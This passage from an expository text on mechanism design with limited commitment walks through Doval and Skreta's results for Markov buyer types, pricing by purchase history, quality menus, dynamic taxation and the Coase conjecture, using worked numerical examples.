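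When a buyer's next type depends on more than the present one, an economist can sometimes fix the problem by redefining the type. If the family's type consists of its values in the last two seasons, the next type depends only on the present one. The same holds for Loginova and Taylor's buyer, whose value in each period is high with a fixed probability that only she knows, once her type includes that probability along with today's value. The buyer then has more to report, and the firm has to form beliefs about more possible types.

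### Selling tomorrow's price under full commitment

When a buyer's value changes over time, a firm with full commitment can sell her the right to buy at a set price tomorrow before she knows what the good will be worth to her. This would be pointless if her value were fixed.

In the example, 80 of every 100 buyers start with the high value, and the second period again has a weight of 0.9. The best plan with full commitment has two options:

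- A buyer who reports the high value gets the unit today, pays 2.81, and can buy tomorrow's unit at 1.
- A buyer who reports the low value gets nothing today, pays nothing, and can buy tomorrow's unit at 2.

The price of 2.81 is 2 for today's unit plus 0.81 for the right to buy at the low price tomorrow. That right gives the buyer a surplus of 1 if her value is still high, which is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 today, so on average she keeps no surplus. The firm earns 0.8 × (2.81 + 0.9) = 2.968 from buyers who report the high value and 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.2 × 2 = 0.072 from low types who move up and then pay 2, for a total of 3.04.

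This is the same as with fixed values, but only by coincidence. The firm loses 0.072 on high types whose value falls and gains exactly that much from low types whose value rises.

Charging a low price after a high report raises revenue because 8 of the 80 high types drop to the low value. If the firm charged 2 in both periods, those 8 would not buy a second unit, even though it costs nothing to supply, and revenue would be 2.968. At a price of 1 they buy, and the firm has collected the benefit of the lower price in advance. Low types do not take the offer because they would pay 2.81 for a unit worth 1 to them and a discount worth 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18.

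After a low report, the firm keeps tomorrow's price at 2, although only 4 of the 20 low types will then pay it. Cutting the price to 1 would let the firm serve the other 16, a gain of 0.144 per buyer. But a high type who falsely reported the low value would also get the discount. The discount is worth 0.81 to her, while the firm can charge low types only 0.18 for it, so the firm would have to leave every high type a rent of 0.63. That would cost 0.8 × 0.63 = 0.504 per buyer, which is more than the gain.

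We can express the same trade-off as a virtual value. For a buyer who has the low value in both periods, it is

1 − (0.8/0.2) × (0.9 − 0.2)/0.8 = −2.5.

With fixed values, the virtual value was −3. The difference 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 is how much a high value today raises the chance of a high value tomorrow, which economists call an impulse response. The denominator, 0.8, is the chance that a low type stays low. The smaller the impulse response, the less a high type gains by claiming the low value, because her prospects are closer to a low type's. If the impulse response were zero, the virtual value would be 1 and the firm would sell to everyone tomorrow.

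Under full commitment, the terms depend on the buyer's past reports even though her preferences do not depend on her past values. Two buyers who value the second unit at 1 face different prices because one reported a high value a period earlier.

A firm with limited commitment would abandon both parts of this plan. In the second period, it would rather charge 2 to a buyer who had the high value, since she still has it with probability 0.9, and 1 to a buyer who had the low value, since her value has risen with probability only 0.2.

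### Reporting only today's type

Doval and Skreta (2024), in *Mechanism design with limited commitment: Markov environments*, extend the revelation principle to a firm with limited commitment whose buyer's value changes over time. They use a flow direct Blackwell mechanism, where "flow" means a single period, as in "flow payoff". It works like the direct Blackwell mechanism for fixed types, except that the report and the belief concern only the buyer's current type, not her past ones.

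In a Markov environment, any perfect Bayesian equilibrium in which the firm can choose from any collection of mechanisms can be replaced, without changing the firm's or the buyer's payoffs, by one in which the firm offers only flow direct Blackwell mechanisms. As in the fixed-type theorem, every buyer whose current type the firm considers possible accepts and reports truthfully, and the firm then holds the belief that the mechanism outputs. The buyer's behaviour depends only on her current type and the public record.

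The Markov result was originally part of the *Econometrica* paper. It was the second theorem in Doval and Skreta's August 2020 draft, and they kept it in their March 2021 revision. The version published in 2022 covers only fixed types, and its second theorem is the extension to a continuum of types. Doval's CV lists the Markov result as a separate manuscript from April 2022, and the *European Economic Review* published it in 2024.

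The 2024 theorem has the same content as the draft's, with matching conditions and a guarantee of payoffs but not outcomes. In the draft, Doval and Skreta still called the mechanisms canonical and illustrated the theorem with a seller of two different products. By 2024 they were pointing to models of taxation and social insurance as the main uses. The draft's proof covers finitely many types and mechanisms that can output only finitely many messages, and they expected the extension to larger sets to be immediate.

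### The belief before and after the type moves

When the buyer's type is fixed, the firm starts each period with the belief it held at the end of the previous one. This is no longer true when types change, because the buyer's value may change between periods.

Write p for the probability, at the end of the first period, that the buyer had the high value in that period. This is the number that the mechanism outputs. Write ν for the probability, at the start of the second period, that she has the high value now. The firm gets from one to the other by applying the chances of moving:

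ν = 0.9p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.7p.

The firm sets its second price according to ν, with the same threshold of one half as before, and ν reaches one half when p is 3/7, or about 0.43. With fixed values, the firm was indifferent at p = 1/2. It is now willing to charge a buyer 2 at a slightly lower p, because her value may have risen.

Bayes plausibility applies to p, so the beliefs the mechanism outputs must average to the prior of 0.8. After the values change, the average belief is 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.76.

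The mechanism cannot output ν in place of the belief about today's type. Suppose every buyer drew a new value each period from the same distribution, regardless of her old value. Then ν would be the same for everyone. Since the allocation may depend only on the output, the firm would have to give all buyers the same terms today, even though learning their current values would not hurt it later. The belief about today's type avoids this problem because it can differ across buyers even when their current values don't help predict their future ones.

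The two beliefs also differ in which types they rule out. After a mechanism outputs the belief 1, the firm is certain that the buyer has the high value, but at the start of the next period it assigns the low value probability 0.1. The theorem uses ν to determine which types must accept and report truthfully. Doval and Skreta describe the firm as designing its own prior for the next period, which then shifts to reflect possible changes in the buyer's value before the firm can use it.

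### The example without commitment

We now repeat the calculation for a firm with limited commitment. Suppose first that it learns every buyer's type. It then charges 2 in the second period after a high report, when ν is 0.9, and 1 after a low report, when ν is 0.2.

The discount after a low report is worth 0.18 to the low type because she might later become a high type, so the firm can charge her that amount today. The firm does not promise the discount, but she can expect it because a price of 1 will be best for the firm once it believes she is a low type. Refusing to pay is worth nothing to her, because the firm can again believe that anyone who refuses is a high type.

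A high type who reports the low value would pay 0.18 for a discount worth 0.81 and gain 0.63. To get her to report truthfully, the firm can charge her at most 2 − 0.63 = 1.37 for the first unit. Revenue comes to

0.8 × 1.37 + 0.2 × 0.18 + 0.9 × (0.8 × 0.9 × 2 + 0.2 × 1) = 2.61.

Without a fee for being treated as a low type tomorrow, the shop could charge only for units. It would have to open at 2 − 0.81 = 1.19 and would earn only 2.43. With fixed values, the shop could not charge such a fee, because a buyer who is sure to value the unit at 1 gains nothing from a discount to 1.

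Semi-separation earns more. At an opening price of 2, suppose that 65 of the 80 high types get the unit, while 15 high types and all 20 low types get nothing. The firm's belief about those without a unit is 15/35 = 3/7. By the second period, 13.5 of the 15 high types still have the high value on average, and 4 of the 20 low types have moved up, so 17.5 of the 35 buyers have the high value. The firm is just willing to charge 2 again. Revenue is

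0.65 × 2 + 0.9 × 0.76 × 2 = 2.67.

With fixed values, the firm had to leave 20 high types unserved to keep its later price at 2. When values change over time, it needs to leave only 15 unserved, because some low types become high types.

The curve from the fixed-value example confirms that no other mechanism does better. Each belief p now contributes

v(p) = q(p) × [2p − 3(1 − p)] + 0.9 × [2ν + d(p) × (0.1p − 2(1 − p))],

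with q(p) and d(p) defined as before. A later price of 1 adds sales to buyers whose second value is low. A former high type has that value with probability 0.1 and adds her full value of 1. A former low type has it with probability 0.8 and adds her virtual value of −2.5, which gives −2.

| Belief p at the end of period 1 | Belief ν at the start of period 2 | First-period sale | Later price | v(p) |
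|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | no | 1 | −1.44 |
| just below 3/7 | just below 1/2 | no | 1 | −0.09 |
| 3/7 | 1/2 | no | 2 | 0.90 |
| 0.8 | 0.76 | yes | 2 | 2.37 |
| 1 | 0.9 | yes | 2 | 3.62 |

The concave envelope of this curve, which is the smallest concave function on or above it, touches the curve at 0, 3/7 and 1. The prior of 0.8 lies between 3/7 and 1, so the mechanism should output those two beliefs. It outputs belief 1 with probability 0.65 and belief 3/7 with probability 0.35, which gives an expected value of 0.65 × 3.62 + 0.35 × 0.90 = 2.67.

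This is 0.37 less than the firm would earn with full commitment. Most of the gap, 0.30, comes from the 15 high types who go without a unit worth 2 to them in the first period. The other 0.07 comes from the former high types whose value has dropped to 1. The firm would like to have sold them the right to a low price in advance, but it will charge them 2.

### When the firm charges 2 whatever it learns

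The firm has to leave fewer high types unserved when low types are more likely to become high types. If a low type becomes a high type with probability 0.3, the number the firm has to leave unserved falls from 15 in every 100 buyers to 10. The number is 5 at a probability of 0.4 and zero at 0.5.

Take a probability of 0.6. Even a buyer whom the firm has identified as a low type will have the high value tomorrow with probability 0.6, so the firm charges 2 whatever it has learned. A high type gains nothing by hiding. The firm opens at 2, all 80 high types buy, and the firm learns every buyer's type at no cost. In the second period, 84 of every 100 buyers have the high value, so revenue is

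1.6 + 0.9 × 0.84 × 2 = 3.11.

With full commitment, the firm would earn 3.18. The committed firm again charges 2.81 for today's unit and the right to buy tomorrow's at 1. The 8 high types whose value drops also buy tomorrow's unit, which adds 0.07. The firm still charges 2 after a low report, because a discount would add 0.07 from extra sales but cost 0.22 in rents.

An uncommitted firm could announce the same offer, but nobody would pay the extra 0.81, because buyers know the firm will charge 2 tomorrow. Those who accept will still have the high value with probability 0.9, so the firm will expect 1.8 from a price of 2 and 1 from a price of 1.

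Limited commitment therefore hurts the firm in two ways, which the fixed-value example could not separate. The firm cannot promise to ignore what it has learned about a low type, so high types pretend to be low types. It also cannot promise a high type a low future price, so it cannot charge her for that promise in advance. When values change often enough, the first problem disappears but the second remains.

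| | Fixed values | Low type moves up with probability 0.2 | Low type moves up with probability 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm learns every type | 2.50 | 2.61 | 3.11 |
| Best mechanism without commitment | 2.64 | 2.67 | 3.11 |
| Full commitment | 3.04 | 3.04 | 3.18 |

In the last case, a long-term contract that both sides can renegotiate would be enough for the firm to earn 3.18. A buyer who has paid for the right to a price of 1 will not give it up, and the firm has no better offer to make her, because everyone with that right already buys. After a low report, the firm wants to charge 2 anyway. When low types move up with probability only 0.2, renegotiation would undo the plan, as it does when values are fixed.

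This fits an observation that Doval and Skreta take from Marco Battaglini's 2005 work on changing types. Dynamic mechanisms are more often time-consistent when the type changes over time. A mechanism is time-consistent if the designer still wants to carry out the plan when the time comes.

### Why yesterday's type can be dropped

The proof for fixed types removes the buyer's past messages from her strategy. The Markov proof must also remove her past types, and this step uses the three conditions.

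Two buyers who value the unit at 2 today and have the same public record may have valued it differently yesterday, one at 2 and the other at 1. Both have a 0.9 chance of a high value tomorrow. They face the same offers and could copy each other's plans, so each is indifferent between the two plans, like buyers who differ only in their past messages.

Doval and Skreta can therefore average the two plans as they do for fixed types. The firm earns the same as before because its payoff in each period depends only on the current type and allocation.

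This argument can fail if any of the conditions does not hold. In the ski resort example, two families with the same value this summer may have had different values last winter, and so have different prospects for next winter. Then neither family could get the other's payoff by copying its plan. Similarly, two equally ill patients would not benefit equally from the same treatment if one was sicker than the other a month ago.

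Dropping past types also simplifies the incentive constraints. In the example, a high type who falsely reports the low value faces a price of 1 tomorrow. Whatever her value is then, a buyer who truthfully reported the low value could have the same value, and would have the same reasons to report it truthfully. The economist therefore has to rule out only a single lie followed by honest reports. With fixed values, once a high type has convinced the firm that she is a low type, the firm assigns probability zero to her true type, and the theorem does not guarantee that she will report truthfully.

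An economist can analyze a relationship with many periods one period at a time, keeping track only of the future payoffs that the firm and each current type of buyer can expect given the public record so far. Economists already have methods for solving repeated games with this structure, including games with no last period.

### The same payoffs but not the same outcomes

When the buyer's type is fixed, direct Blackwell mechanisms reproduce every equilibrium outcome. When the type follows a Markov process, they reproduce every equilibrium payoff but can miss some outcomes, because an outcome includes past types but not past messages.

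Suppose that the unit comes in red and blue and that neither the buyers nor the firm care which colour is sold. As in the earlier case, low types move up with probability 0.2. Under semi-separation, 70 of every 200 buyers leave the first period without a unit, 30 of them high types and 40 low types. In the second period, 27 of the 30 high types still have the high value and 8 of the 40 low types have acquired it. The firm charges 2 for either colour, and all 35 high-value buyers buy.

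In one equilibrium, the 27 buyers choose red and the 8 choose blue. A mechanism in which buyers report only today's value cannot distinguish the two groups, because they have the same value and the same public record. The counterpart equilibrium gives each of the 35 a red unit with probability 27/35. The average number of units sold of each colour stays the same, and nobody's payoff changes. But any of the 35 can now get a blue unit, whereas in the original equilibrium only buyers whose value had just risen got one.

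The theorem matches only payoffs, so an economist can use it to find the most that the firm can earn, but not every way in which purchases might depend on a customer's earlier values. Doval and Skreta point out that several other results modelled on the revelation principle also match only payoffs.

Outside Markov environments, they expect a similar result to hold, but the firm may need to ask for the buyer's full sequence of past and current types. With two possible values and ten periods, the firm would then have to assign a probability to each of 1,024 possible sequences, whereas in a Markov environment its belief about the buyer is a single number.

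### Taxation and social insurance

Doval and Skreta single out dynamic Mirrlees models as a use for the theorem. These models are named after James Mirrlees, who in 1971 analysed how to tax people when the government can observe their earnings but not their ability to earn. In the dynamic version, ability changes over a person's life, and the government sets taxes and transfers partly to insure people against bad luck. Models of social insurance, such as benefits for people who may or may not be able to work, have the same structure.

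These problems fit the conditions well. The type is a person's current ability, and the allocation is what she earns and what she has left to spend. Economists often assume that ability follows a Markov process and that well-being adds up across years. Because the allocation can affect the next type, the model can also cover people who become more productive by working.

Limited commitment is also realistic in taxation, because one legislature cannot stop a later one from rewriting the tax code. If high earnings reveal lasting ability, people have a reason to earn less now, just as the factories in Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole's model had a reason to produce less.

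Earlier work covered only parts of this problem. Doval and Skreta cite studies by Emmanuel Farhi and Iván Werning, by Marek Kapička, and by Stefanie Stantcheva in which ability changes over time but the government can commit. Studies of governments that cannot commit, including those by Christopher Sleet and Şevin Yeltekin and by Mikhail Golosov and Luigi Iovino, assume that private information does not persist from one period to the next. Doval and Skreta attribute this assumption to the difficulties with the revelation principle. Golosov and Iovino study social insurance for a large population. Without persistence, every period starts afresh, as in a repeated game, and they use this to find the best equilibrium.

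In the selling example, suppose that every buyer has the high value tomorrow with probability 0.76, whatever her value today. The firm then learns nothing useful for tomorrow from a purchase, so it charges 2 in both periods, sells to every high-value buyer, and earns 2.97. With full commitment, it would sell everyone the right to tomorrow's unit in advance at a price of 1 and earn 3.18. The uncommitted firm loses 0.22 because it cannot sell this right, but no buyer has any reason to hide her value. A model without persistence therefore captures a government's temptation to break its promises but misses the ratchet effect.

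The theorem lets economists study both at once. They can model a government that chooses each year how much to learn about people's abilities and what to give them based on what it learns, subject to truthful reporting, participation and Bayes plausibility. Next year's government starts from the resulting beliefs, adjusted for the chance that abilities have changed.

Solving such a model is a separate task. With many ability levels, finding the best beliefs is difficult for the same reason as when a seller faces a continuum of fixed values.

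## Quality menus that keep the firm from learning too much

In the selling example, all units are identical, so the firm can limit what it learns only by selling to everyone or by leaving some willing buyers without a unit. A firm that makes several versions of a product can also choose which versions to offer. A menu with more versions suits each buyer better, but the firm learns more about her from her choice. Doval and Skreta analyze this trade-off in their August 2020 draft, using the theorem for Markov environments.

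### A product of chosen quality, then a second good

Suppose a firm sells a printer and later a supply of ink, or a car and later a maintenance plan. The first sale follows Michael Mussa and Sherwin Rosen's 1978 model. A buyer of type θ who gets a product of quality q and pays x gains θq − x, and the product costs the firm cq²/2 to make, where c is a cost parameter. The firm knows only that θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

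The second good costs nothing to supply. The buyer values it at either 1 or r, where r < 1, and learns which only after the first sale. Because the high value is normalized to 1, r is also the ratio of the low value to the high one. The probability of the high value is θ, so buyers who care most about quality are also the most likely to pay a lot later. Neither side discounts the second period.

After the first sale, the firm has a belief about the buyer's type. If the average type under that belief is m, the buyer has the high value with probability m. A price of 1 then earns m and a price of r earns r, so the firm charges 1 if m is above r and r if m is below r.

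### Why only the average belief matters

A continuum of types usually makes the firm's problem very hard, but here the firm needs to keep track of only one number, m.

In the first sale, raising the quality sold to type θ lets buyers with higher types, a share 1 − θ of the total, keep more surplus. The virtual value of quality is therefore θ − (1 − θ) = 2θ − 1. In a direct Blackwell mechanism, all buyers who induce the same belief get the same quality q. If their average type is m, the firm earns an average of (2m − 1)q − cq²/2 from them. This is highest at q = (2m − 1)/c if m is above one half and at q = 0 otherwise.

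Charging r instead of 1 in the second sale adds sales to buyers whose later value turns out to be low, which happens to type θ with probability 1 − θ. It also raises the rents of higher types, who make up a share 1 − θ of buyers. The two factors of 1 − θ cancel, so the low value has the same virtual value for every type, r − (1 − r) = 2r − 1.

Adding the two sales gives the firm's payoff from a belief with average m:

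- if the later price is 1: (2m − 1)²/(2c) + m
- if the later price is r: (2m − 1)²/(2c) + m + (1 − m)(2r − 1)

The first term counts only when m is above one half. This simplification depends on the uniform distribution and on a high value having probability θ. Doval and Skreta chose these assumptions so they could use existing information design methods.

### The firm's plan with full commitment

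A firm that can commit can treat the two sales separately. In the first, it sells quality (2θ − 1)/c to each type above one half and nothing to the rest. In the second, it charges everyone r if r is above one half, because the virtual value 2r − 1 is then positive, and 1 otherwise.

The later price does not depend on what the buyer bought, although every buyer whose type is above one half reveals it exactly by the quality she chooses. If r is 0.75, for example, the firm knows that a buyer of type 0.95 will almost certainly have the high value, yet it charges her 0.75. Without commitment it would charge her 1, and she would expect that when choosing her first product.

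### Four regimes without commitment

The draft's solution depends on r. In the table, m₁ and m₂ are the endpoints of an interval of types whose average is r. The boundary between the last two rows is (2 + 3c)/(4(1 + c)), which is 2/3 when c = 2.

| Low value r | Types that get nothing at first | Types that share one quality | Types that get their own quality | Later price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 1/4 | below 1/2 | none | above 1/2 | 1 for everyone |
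| 1/4 to 1/2 | below 2r | none | above 2r | 1 for everyone |
| 1/2 to the boundary | below m₁ | m₁ to m₂ | above m₂ | r up to m₂, 1 above |
| above the boundary | below 1/2 | m₁ to m₂ | 1/2 to m₁, and above m₂ | r up to m₂, 1 above |

When r is below one quarter, the firm loses nothing by being unable to commit. The buyers who get no product have an average type of one quarter, so the firm still wants to charge them a price of 1 later. It must learn only that their types are below one half, because if it knew more, it would cut the price for the lowest types.

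When r is between one quarter and one half, the average type among buyers below one half is too low to justify a later price of 1. The firm therefore removes its lowest qualities from the menu, and more buyers go without a product. Suppose r = 0.4 and c = 2. If all types below 0.8 buy nothing, their average is 0.4 and the firm is just willing to charge them 1. Types between 0.5 and 0.8 lose the product they would have bought under commitment, which costs the firm 0.009 per buyer. Keeping the full menu and cutting the later price for types below one half would cost 0.075 per buyer.

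When r is above one half, the firm wants to keep the later price low, so it pools some types above r with types below it, selling one intermediate quality to an interval of types whose average is exactly r. In the third regime, the interval extends below one half, to buyers whom a committed firm would not serve. With r = 0.6 and c = 2, for example, types from about 0.44 to 0.76 all get quality 0.1. The highest types get the same quality as under commitment and pay 1 later, because giving them an unsuitable quality would cost the firm more than the higher later price does.

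The firm can observe each buyer's choice because the menu is too coarse for that choice to reveal what the firm does not want to learn. Unlike in the selling example, the firm needs neither rationing nor buyers who randomise.

### The pool when the later values are 1 and 0.75

Let c = 2 and r = 0.75. A firm that could commit to its later price would sell quality θ − 0.5 to each type above 0.5 and then charge everyone 0.75 later. It would earn 0.042 + 0.75 = 0.792 per buyer.

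Without commitment, the firm has to pool any type above 0.75 with lower types if that type is to pay 0.75 later. The average type in the pool must be 0.75, so the pool runs from 0.75 − w to 0.75 + w for some half-width w. Everyone in it gets quality 0.25, which suits the middle type.

Giving a buyer the wrong quality costs the firm (θ − 0.75)², the square of her distance from the middle. Widening the pool slightly adds one buyer at each end, which costs 2w². In return, the buyer at the top end keeps the low later price. She will have the low value with probability 0.25 − w, and a sale to her is then worth the virtual value of 0.5 to the firm.

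| Types in the pool | Cost of widening it slightly | Gain from widening it slightly |
|---|---|---|
| 0.65 to 0.85 | 0.020 | 0.075 |
| 0.60 to 0.90 | 0.045 | 0.050 |
| 0.55 to 0.95 | 0.080 | 0.025 |

The cost and the gain are equal when w is about 0.155, so the pool runs from about 0.60 to 0.90. Types between 0.50 and 0.60 get their own qualities, from 0 to 0.10, and types above 0.90 get qualities from 0.40 to 0.50 and pay 1 later. In theory, the firm earns 0.787, only 0.005 less than with commitment. For any c and r in the fourth regime, the same reasoning gives 4w²/c = (2r − 1)(1 − r − w).

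### Where the solution can be carried out

The draft's four regimes solve a relaxed problem that omits some of the incentive constraints. A buyer's surplus from any option on the menu is linear in her type. The slope is the option's quality, plus the discount 1 − r if the later price is r. The gain from switching to an option with a steeper slope rises with the buyer's type, so the slope that buyers choose cannot fall as their type rises.

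The example breaks this rule. The slope is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 just below type 0.90 and 0.40 just above it, because the better product comes without the later discount. For the buyer at the top of the pool, the better product is worth 0.14 more but the lost discount is worth 0.23, so the firm would have to charge 0.09 less for the better product to attract her. But a buyer of type 0.70 loses only 0.07 by switching, so at that price she would switch too and gain 0.02, which is the "take the money and run" strategy again.

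The draft states that its fourth regime is valid if r is at least (1 + c)/(2 + c), which the example just satisfies, but this bound is too loose. *Purchase history and product personalization* (Doval and Skreta, 2022), which grew out of the draft's example, requires r to be at least 1/2 + c/4. With c = 2, no r below 1 satisfies this. The third regime is never valid. The first is always valid, and the second is valid if 2c is at least (4r − 1)²/(1 − 2r), which with c = 2 means r up to about 0.43. Above that, the relaxed solution gives the lowest types a later discount, and the compensation that higher types would then need also attracts the lowest types.

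When c = 2 and r = 0.75, the firm can still get close to the relaxed solution. Suppose it sells quality 0.24 to types from 0.60 to 0.90 and quality 0.49 to the types above, both at a price of 0.14. The extra 0.25 of quality exactly offsets losing the later discount of 0.25, so no type gains by switching. The firm earns 0.7866, against 0.7869 in the relaxed solution. It sells the better product for less than the 0.24 it costs to make and recovers the money by charging its buyers 1 later.

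With c = 1, r = 0.75 meets the 2022 condition exactly, and the relaxed solution works as it stands:

| Types | Quality | First price | Later price |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.5 | none | 0 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 to 0.625 | 0 to 0.25 | 0 to 0.14 | 0.75 |
| 0.625 to 0.875 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| above 0.875 | 0.75 to 1 | 0.30 to 0.53 | 1 |

A committed firm would sell every quality from 0 to 1. This one sells nothing between 0.25 and 0.5 or between 0.5 and 0.75.

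### Earlier models of pricing by purchase history

Most earlier models fix the product and let the firm choose only its price. In Curtis Taylor's 2004 model, one firm can sell its customer list to another, which uses the list to set personal prices. The effect on firms and buyers depends largely on whether buyers foresee the sale. Alessandro Acquisti and Hal Varian (2005) found that a firm that can commit gains nothing from basing prices on purchase history if its customers are rational and their values stay the same. Doval and Skreta cite Acquisti and Varian, along with Hart and Tirole, for the result that a firm without commitment does price by purchase history and earns less because of it.

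In such models, the firm observes only whether the buyer accepted a price, so it can affect what it learns only through that price. A firm that also designs its product line decides how detailed the purchase history can be. Doval and Skreta conclude that consumer data depend on what firms choose to sell as well as on what consumers choose to buy.

Rossella Argenziano and Alessandro Bonatti study a later seller who sees how much the buyer bought earlier. Their first seller does not design a product line, so the ratchet effect only reduces purchases further, whereas in Doval and Skreta's model some buyers get more quality than under commitment. Ching-Jen Sun (2014) repeats the Mussa–Rosen sale in both periods and finds that a firm may offer just one variety in the first. Juanjuan Zhang (2011) shows that two competing firms may choose the same product, so that a customer's choice between them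 reveals nothing.

### Fewer products when a second firm sets the later price

The seller of the second good is often a different company. The 2023 revision of *Purchase history and product personalization* (Doval and Skreta, 2021; final version in the *RAND Journal of Economics*, 2026) allows for this. The first firm sells the product of variable quality and receives a share γ of the second firm's profit. The second firm sees what the buyer purchased and sets its price accordingly. If γ is 1, the model is equivalent to the draft's single-firm model. If γ is 0, the firms are separate, and the second firm's pricing hurts the first firm only because buyers demand compensation for it. A value in between can represent a commission or a fee for customer data.

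As a benchmark, Doval and Skreta let the first firm commit to the terms of both sales. With this commitment, the firm offers every quality up to 1/c, the same range it would offer if it knew each buyer's type. If its share of later profits is below 1 and r is below one half, it also gives buyers of better products better terms on the second good, as when a business-class ticket includes drinks that economy passengers must buy.

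Without that commitment, the first firm offers only some of these products. Its choice of which to drop depends on what the second firm would charge if it knew nothing about the buyer. In a premium market, where r is below one half, the second firm would charge 1. The first firm then drops its lowest qualities, so that even a buyer of its cheapest remaining product looks like a good prospect to the second firm.

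In a mass market, where r is above one half, the second firm would charge r. If the first firm's share of later profits is small, it keeps the later price at r for everyone by offering only one or two product tiers. If its share is large, it wants the second firm to identify the highest types, and it adds a separate high-end range to compensate those buyers for paying 1 later.

If different purchases lead to different later prices, the product line must have a gap. Doval and Skreta prove this for any menu of qualities and prices when the probability of a high later value is a convex function of the buyer's type. In the uniform case, the slope rule implies that the gap in quality must be at least 1 − r to make up for the lost discount.

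### Who gains when the firm drops products

In a premium market, the missing products leave no type of buyer better off. With a single firm and, as before, r = 0.4 and c = 2, a buyer of type 0.9 gets quality 0.4 whether or not the firm can commit, but she pays 0.325 without commitment and 0.28 with it. Without commitment she has fewer cheaper products to switch to, so the firm can leave her less surplus. Every type above 0.8 loses 0.045, types between 0.5 and 0.8 lose all the surplus they would have had, and the firm's profit also falls.

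In a mass market, some buyers are better off than under commitment. In the example with c = 1, types between 0.625 and 0.875 gain up to 0.016. Many of them get a better product than a committed firm would sell them, and the compensation meant for the highest types also raises their surplus. Types above 0.875 lose up to 0.031 because the compensation falls short of the discount they give up.

Doval and Skreta also consider a privacy policy under which the first firm controls both its product line and the data that the second firm sees. The first firm then shares no data and restores the full product line, which raises its profit. This resembles an earlier result by Giacomo Calzolari and Alessandro Pavan, who found conditions under which a seller prefers to keep its dealings with a buyer private.

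Whether privacy benefits buyers depends on the market. In the premium example, it would give them back everything they lost, since they pay 1 for the second good either way. In the mass-market example, it would help types above 0.875 and hurt types between 0.625 and 0.875.

Buyers as a whole can also lose from being able to hide their purchases. *Privacy and Personalization in a Dynamic Model* (Chen, 2025) studies a firm whose products differ in style rather than quality, so each buyer prefers the products closest to her taste. The firm offers two products at first and one later. Chen compares the equilibria that are best for the firm and finds that letting the buyer hide her purchase history raises total surplus and the firm's expected profit but lowers the buyer's expected surplus.

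## When plain posted prices are the best the firm can do

A firm that sells one standard good cannot limit what it learns by redesigning its menu. It can still choose between posting a price and using a more elaborate mechanism, such as a lottery or a device that hides some of the buyers' answers. In the two-period selling example, no mechanism earns more than posting an opening price of 2, but that example has only two buyer types and a last period. Economists have studied this choice most closely for durable goods, which each buyer purchases only once.

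### The durable good and the Coase conjecture

In 1972 Ronald Coase imagined one person who owned all the land in a country. The owner sells some of it at the monopoly price and keeps the rest off the market. The owner then gains by selling a little more at a lower price, because the fall in land value hurts only the earlier buyers. The same incentive returns after each sale. Buyers who foresee the price cuts will not pay the monopoly price, so Coase conjectured that a seller who can change its price quickly loses its monopoly power almost at once.

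Suppose that a durable unit is worth 2 in total to a high type and 1 to a low type, and that 80 of every 100 buyers are high types. The firm can name a new price every period, without end, and both sides discount each period by 0.9. With full commitment, it would keep the price at 2 forever and earn 1.6 per buyer. Without commitment, it earns 1.07:

| Period | Price | Buyers per 100 | Revenue per buyer, valued at the start |
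|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.19 | 60 high types | 0.714 |
| 2 | 1.10 | 20 high types | 0.198 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 20 low types | 0.162 |

We can find the prices by working backwards. The firm never needs to charge less than 1, because everyone buys at that price. A high type gains 0.9 by waiting one period for a price of 1, so she pays at most 1.1 now. One period earlier, she pays at most 1.19.

Some high types must again wait to buy. After 60 high types have bought, the remaining buyers are half high types and half low types, and the firm earns the same by charging 1 immediately as by charging 1.1 and then 1. If more than 60 had bought, the firm would charge 1 immediately, and no high type would have paid 1.19.

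Now suppose the firm can change its price about ten times as often, so that the discount factor between offers is 0.99. The opening price falls to 1.02 and revenue to 1.008. As the time between offers approaches zero, revenue falls to 1, the value of the good to the customer who values it least. Nancy Stokey proved a version of the conjecture in 1981, followed by Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Jean Tirole in 1985, and Faruk Gul, Hugo Sonnenschein and Robert Wilson in 1986.

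The conjecture needs several conditions. One is that even the lowest value exceeds the cost of supply, called the gap case. The firm then eventually sells to everyone, and buyers can reason backwards from the last price. Without a gap, sales need not end, and Ausubel and Deneckere showed that a very patient seller can earn close to the monopoly profit. With two types, the conjecture fails if the low value is 0, because the firm charges 2, sells to every high type, and has no reason to cut its price afterwards.

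The cost must also stay the same. If the unit costs 1.5 to make today and the cost will fall below 1 only in several years, the firm has no reason to offer a price of 1 before then. High types who know this will pay more today.

Selling several versions of the product also helps the firm. Nava and Schiraldi (2019), in *Differentiated durable goods monopoly*, show that the firm then earns more than it could in a single round of sales at prices that serve every buyer. Profits fall to that level as price changes become instantaneous, at least in stationary equilibria. Suppose that a basic version is worth 2 to high types and 1 to low types, and a better version is worth 4 to high types and 1 to low types. At prices of 1 and 3, every buyer buys at once, so the firm earns 2.6 and has no remaining buyers for whom it might cut the price.

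### Two periods and a device that hides refusals

The early proofs assumed that the seller could only post prices. Vasiliki Skreta removed that restriction in 2006, in a model with a fixed number of periods and a buyer whose value can lie anywhere in an interval. The seller can offer any mechanism in which it sees the buyer's message, but Skreta found that the best one is still to post a price in every period.

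In the August 2020 draft of their paper on the revelation principle, Doval and Skreta study the two-period version of this problem but let the mechanism hide the buyer's message, as a direct Blackwell mechanism does. A sufficiently patient seller then does better by offering two prices in the first period, one that guarantees the unit and one that gives only a chance of it.

Suppose that values are uniform between 0 and 1 and that the second period has a weight of 0.9.

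| Scheme | First period | Second price | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full commitment | 0.50; types above 0.50 buy | 0.50 | 0.2500 |
| Posted prices | 0.465; types above 0.85 buy | 0.42 | 0.2327 |
| Two prices with rationing | 0.47 for a guaranteed unit, which types above 0.91 choose; 0.41 for a one-in-three chance, which types from 0.41 to 0.91 choose | 0.455 | 0.2348 |

With posted prices, everyone who did not buy has a value below 0.85, so the firm cuts its price to 0.42. With rationing, the buyers left without a unit are those with values below 0.41, who would not pay that price, and two thirds of those with values between 0.41 and 0.91. The firm cannot tell the two groups apart, but together they include just enough high-value buyers that it charges 0.455 instead of 0.37.

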